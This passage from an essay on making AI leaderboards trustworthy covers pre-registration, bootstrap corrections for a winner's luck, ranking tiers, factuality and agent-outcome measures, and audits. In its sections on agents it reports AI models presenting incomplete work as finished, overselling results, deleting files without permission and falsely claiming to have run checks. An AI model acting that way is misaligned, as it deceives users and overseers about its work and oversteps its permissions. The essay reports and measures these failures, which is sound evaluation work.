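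An evaluator could also take prompts from an open crowd and have a panel judge the responses. This works for a question about tax, but less well for a letter of condolence to a colleague, because the panel members don't know the recipient.

### Fixing the rules before the votes

A reliable ranking would require developers and platforms to register in advance the choices that can alter its result. Leading medical journals have refused since 2005 to publish clinical trials that were not registered in advance, which stops researchers from measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that worked. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four ranking methods, which could give different results on the same crowdsourced data. Someone who chooses the method after seeing the votes may therefore also determine which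 model ranks first.

A public register for a ranking would record:

- the exact version of each model, with its settings and any instructions it receives before the user's prompt
- every private version that the developer tests, with its score
- the number of votes a model needs before its score counts
- the rule that combines the votes, including the treatment of ties, the filters, the weights for different prompts and any correction for style.

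Arena's rules already include some of these requirements. Once testing of a public model begins, the developer cannot pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Under conditions Arena set out in April 2026, a developer may also enter a model shortly before its release, but only if it publicly promises to release the model within two weeks of the score and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can evaluate it again.

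These conditions address the problem that Llama 4 Maverick exposed, but they have two gaps. First, a written promise needs checking, especially when a company runs the model on its own computers and can change it unseen. Second, the rules let a developer choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shapes every response. A developer could submit the right model with instructions to be warm and thorough, while customers who use it without those instructions get plainer responses. Publishing the system prompt would close this second gap with almost no effort.

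A platform could check for a switched model with the tools attackers use to recognise models. It would send identical prompts to the version in its battles and to the public version, then train a program to tell the responses apart. If both are the same model with the same settings, the program should be right about half the time on new responses. On 200 responses, it would seldom score above 57% by chance, so a score of 65% would be good evidence of a difference.

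Developers are less likely to accept publishing every private score. A company may not want rivals to see its failed experiments and might test somewhere else instead. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, including letting the public try models before release. A reasonable compromise would keep the scores secret during testing and publish them all, under the models' codenames, when the developer launches any model from that group. Readers could then see whether a first place was the best of two attempts or of 27. For models that a developer enters, You-Rank-We-Rank would remove most of the remaining gain from luck.

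Fixed rules also delay useful corrections. For example, once Arena found that its voters favoured the left-hand response, it had good reason to adjust for that bias. A platform can make such corrections by revising its rules on announced dates and publishing the ranking under both the old and new rules for a while.

### How much of a first place is luck

Luck inflates the leader's score in any close ranking, even if nobody tested in private, just as it inflates the score of the best of several private versions. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

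Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, worked out how to estimate this inflation for tests with a fixed list of tasks. ("SOTA" stands for state of the art, the label developers use for a record score.) They use a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating a study by drawing again and again from the data already collected:

1. Take a test with N tasks and draw a smaller number, m, at random. The same task may come up more than once.
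2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks alone.
3. Note how far the winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeds the same model's score on the full test.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the excess.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks vary more.

The result is the estimated inflation of first place. The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

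Each draw uses fewer tasks than the full test. On a test with 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues draw 268. If two models are really tied, one will still lead slightly in the recorded data, and an ordinary bootstrap keeps favoring that model. With fewer tasks, chance outweighs the small lead and the two models swap places more often, as they would if someone ran the test afresh.

| Test | Tasks | Models | Leader's score | After correction | Models in the top tier |
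|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

A correction of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified is larger than seven of the 13 rises in that test's record in 2025. The inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

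Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each of 14 tests in half, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. But the method can overcorrect. In a simulation where one model was truly 10 points better than the only other model, luck had inflated its score by less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted about 0.18.

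### Turning five scores into two tiers

The same draws show how often each model takes each rank. Xu and colleagues use them to give every model a range of ranks, leaving out the top and bottom 10% of its results. They then group models into tiers, starting from the top. A model joins the current tier if at least one rank falls within its range and the ranges of all models already in the tier. Otherwise it starts a new tier.

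The tier rule also works with the rank spreads Arena already publishes. Suppose five models have scores 5 points apart, each with a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, which is typical of a model with about 40,000 votes.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,526 | 1,522 to 1,530 | 1st to 2nd |
| B | 1,521 | 1,517 to 1,525 | 1st to 3rd |
| C | 1,516 | 1,512 to 1,520 | 2nd to 4th |
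| D | 1,511 | 1,507 to 1,515 | 3rd to 5th |
| E | 1,506 | 1,502 to 1,510 | 4th to 5th |

Under Arena's rule, C can rank no higher than second, because A's whole interval lies above C's. C can rank as low as fourth, because the intervals of A, B and D all reach above the bottom of C's.

A and B could both be first or second, so they share the top tier. C joins them because all three could be second, the only place they have in common. D can't be second, so it starts a new tier, and E joins D because both could be fourth or fifth.

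Tiers can also hide differences between models. In the example, C shares a tier with A even though it is 10 points below A and only 5 above D, and voters almost certainly prefer A to C. Tiers are a convenient summary of uncertain ranks, but for comparing two particular models, the difference between their scores is a better guide.

The number of models in a tier also depends on how cautious the evaluator wants to be. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models share the top tier when the ranges contain 80% of each model's results, 24 at 95%, and 29 at 99%. A developer whose model ranks 20th would benefit from a higher percentage, which is another reason to fix it in advance.

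### From fixed tests to votes

The method can in principle be applied to votes, but the proof does not cover them. On a fixed test, every model attempts every task, so each task drawn gives a result for every model, while a battle involves only two models out of hundreds. An evaluator would have to draw a sample of battles, refit the Bradley-Terry model and repeat this thousands of times. Sampling voters, with all their votes, would be better than sampling individual battles, because votes from one person reflect that person's tastes.

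The random error in Arena scores shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as the correction requires. But Xu and colleagues also assume a fixed set of models and independent tasks from the same source. Arena adds and removes models, their vote totals differ widely, and its prompts change from month to month.

Two of the study's rankings, AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, rest on judgement, but they use fixed prompts and AI judges. Xu and colleagues reused the recorded verdicts, so their ranges don't include any variation from rerunning the judges.

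If the five leading models on Arena were equally good and each had about 40,000 votes, the highest score would be inflated by about 2 points on average, which is close to the usual gap between neighbouring models. With 3,000 votes each, the inflation would be about 7 points.

No correction of this kind can account for unpublished scores. If a developer tests 27 versions and publishes one, the bootstrap treats it as a single entry, so disclosure has to come before the statistical correction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting and leaked questions can add further bias.

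### Checking votes against facts

Measuring preference precisely doesn't show what else it predicts. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare votes with results on questions that have right answers.

The easiest way to check whether votes reflect accuracy is to include pairs in which one response is known to be correct. These pairs can test voters as a whole as well as catch careless ones. If voters choose the correct response in 55% of the pairs, the ranking is weak evidence of accuracy on that kind of question, but at 90% it is fairly strong evidence. A platform could publish this percentage for each subject beside the scores.

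Arena has gone further by checking responses from real battles. In July 2026 it added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Software picks out the claims in each response that someone could verify on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average wins the factual comparison. The combined ranking then looks for the scores that make this total as small as possible, apart from a small technical penalty:

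0.75 × misfit with people's votes + 0.25 × misfit with the factual comparisons

Suppose A wins 54% of votes against B, a lead of 28 rating points, but averages only 40% in the factual comparisons. With just these two models, the combined win rate is 0.75 × 54% + 0.25 × 40%, or 50.5%, and the lead shrinks to about 3 points.

The first results cover more than 2 million claims. About 87% of the claims in text battles were true. Across models, preference and accuracy had only a weak positive relationship, and Arena describes the two as "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated. As accuracy got more weight, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models rose or stayed flat, while those of Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed flat.

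This is the most direct evidence so far on whether votes predict accuracy in everyday use, and it suggests that they predict it poorly. However, Compar:IA's votes showed correlations of about 0.7 with exam scores. Those comparisons included many weak and strong models, which makes a correlation easier to find, and exams test reasoning as well as facts. Votes seem to track general ability fairly well but fail to reflect many individual errors.

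The factual check also has weaknesses. It uses an average, so padding can raise a response's score. A response with four true claims and one false one scores about 80%, and adding five obvious truths raises that to about 90% without removing the error. The checkers are also AI systems, and Arena warns in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* that they are "very pedantic". The 25% weight has no correct value. Arena chose it as a balance, and readers can't yet change it.

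### Checking whether the work got done

When an AI model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps, an evaluator can look at what happened instead of asking which answer reads better. Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, dispenses with pairwise votes. The site gives each session a model at random and records the results. For each measure, a model's score is

effect = average result in its own sessions − average result if every model were equally likely

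If users approve 62% of the tasks that one model finishes and the average is 55%, its effect is +7 points.

Random assignment makes this comparison fair, because without it one model might get harder jobs than another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound better than it is, in 1.8% of recorded coding sessions. It warns against comparing models on such figures, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

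Arena's ranking originally averaged five measures, which Arena has since updated. Two used the session record to track how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it called tools that did not exist. The other three depended on whether the user approved the result, praised or complained about it, and accepted or rejected a correction.

A user who asked for a spreadsheet and opened it is a better judge than a stranger comparing two paragraphs. But "confirmed success" still means only that the user believed the task was done. Arena itself found agents that presented incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing", and a user fooled by this would give the same approval as for real success.

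Arena introduced the Alignment Index in October 2026 to detect this kind of behaviour. Arena says the index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions, and that the failures included deleting files without permission and falsely claiming to have run checks. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 3,300. With that many sessions, a failure rate of 1.8% would have a margin of error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the index can separate models with very different failure rates but not those with similar ones.

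A third Arena test shows how much a judge can miss by reading only the final reply. For a safety ranking published on 3 December 2026, Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request to 15 downloadable models, five times per model, in an environment cut off from the internet. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with rates from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, so a judge who read only the refusal would have marked it as safe.

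Repeating each request also affected the results. The average model complied at least once in five attempts on 28.8% of requests, nearly twice its rate on a single attempt. This design uses realistic prompts from a crowd and makes the comparison fair by giving every model the same test. However, another set of AI models graded the runs, which remains a weakness.

The most obvious way to check code is to run it against tests, but code can pass and still be too convoluted to keep. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 therefore assesses whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into it, would merge the change. This is still a judgement, but it applies a professional standard to a decision that maintainers make every day.

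For simple applications, votes may match outcomes more closely than they do for factual questions, because visitors can see at once when a button doesn't work but may not notice a wrong date in a long answer. Arena has tested AI agents that judge an application by using it. When Arena trained a model with these agents' verdicts as the only reward, the model gained 50 Arena points.

### Measuring whether people do better

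The strongest test of a model's usefulness is a randomised trial. An evaluator randomly assigns people to model A or model B, lets them work and measures a result such as exam marks or the time taken to fix a fault. This result doesn't depend on whether people enjoyed using the model.

People's impressions can be a poor guide to such results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The trial also compared AI with no AI, not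 one model with another. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of benefit.

Trials are too expensive to rank hundreds of models. If 60% of people complete a task with one model and 65% with another, an evaluator needs about 1,500 people per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 60% and 62%, the evaluator needs about 9,300 per model. It is more practical to run a trial on a few models that are far apart in the ranking. If the higher-ranked ones don't help people more, the cheaper measure used to rank them isn't a valid measure of how much models help people, and the evaluator should stop claiming that it is.

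### Letting outsiders check

An audit has to cover the votes as well as the formula. Arena has been open about the formula. LMArena released the code behind its rankings in December 2025, and Arena published the full history of its tables in April 2026. Outsiders can use that history to see which companies' models rose or fell after a rule change.

When a model's rank changes after Arena changes its rules, outsiders can't tell whether the new rules or new votes moved it. Separating the two causes requires recalculating the ranking under the old rules with the same votes. Arena says in its rules that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data, but it releases only a fraction of the votes, which is enough to test whether the code works but not to confirm a published score.

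A full audit would need every vote with a code for the voter, the votes that filters removed, the private model versions and the list of paying customers. Publishing all of it would expose users' conversations and help attackers. A platform could instead give independent auditors confidential access, as companies do with their accounts, and release the votes without the prompts after a few months. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's vote file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a vote, so that auditors could later confirm that nobody had edited the file.

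The auditors need to be free to publish what they find. Arena's Academic Partnerships Program usefully funds outside researchers, but a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to go easy on Arena, just as Arena has a reason to go easy on the developers that pay it.

Tests with checkable outcomes are easier to audit because outsiders can rerun them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an academic project, provides standard software for testing agents and validated it with 21,730 runs on nine models. The software cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. Nobody can rerun a crowd's votes this way, so a ranking based on votes needs better records to be equally trustworthy.

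### The case against a single overall ranking

Even a ranking that followed all these steps would have to combine votes across groups of people and kinds of task that favour different models, and those votes can't determine how much each group or task should count.

Models also differ in price. In August 2026, Arena said that a single ranking of agents by performance alone was "no longer sufficient", and began to show results by type of task and by cost. Its table from that month marks each model that no cheaper model outperforms (Arena, 2026).

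| Model | Net improvement | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | +9.78% | $1.11 |
| GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | +8.90% | $0.97 |
| GPT 5.5 (High) | +7.73% | $0.74 |

Defenders of an overall ranking reply that buyers need a single answer. A school or a small firm can't test 400 models, or even read eight tables, and it will eventually pick one model. If evaluators refuse to publish an overall ranking, journalists and salespeople will make their own, probably with weights that nobody can inspect, whereas readers can at least criticize a published default.

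That argument is strong when one model beats another at everything, because the order is the same whatever the weights. An evaluator can safely publish that part of the ranking, and it may be enough to rule out most of the 400 models. The argument is much weaker for the few that remain, because the choice among them depends on the buyer.

Suppose, as a simplification, that one point of net improvement means one fewer failed task per hundred. Switching from the cheapest model in the table to the best then prevents about 4.5 failures per hundred tasks and costs $104 more. The switch pays off if a failure costs the buyer more than about $23. A law firm checking contracts would probably choose the best model, and a shop writing product descriptions would probably choose the cheapest.
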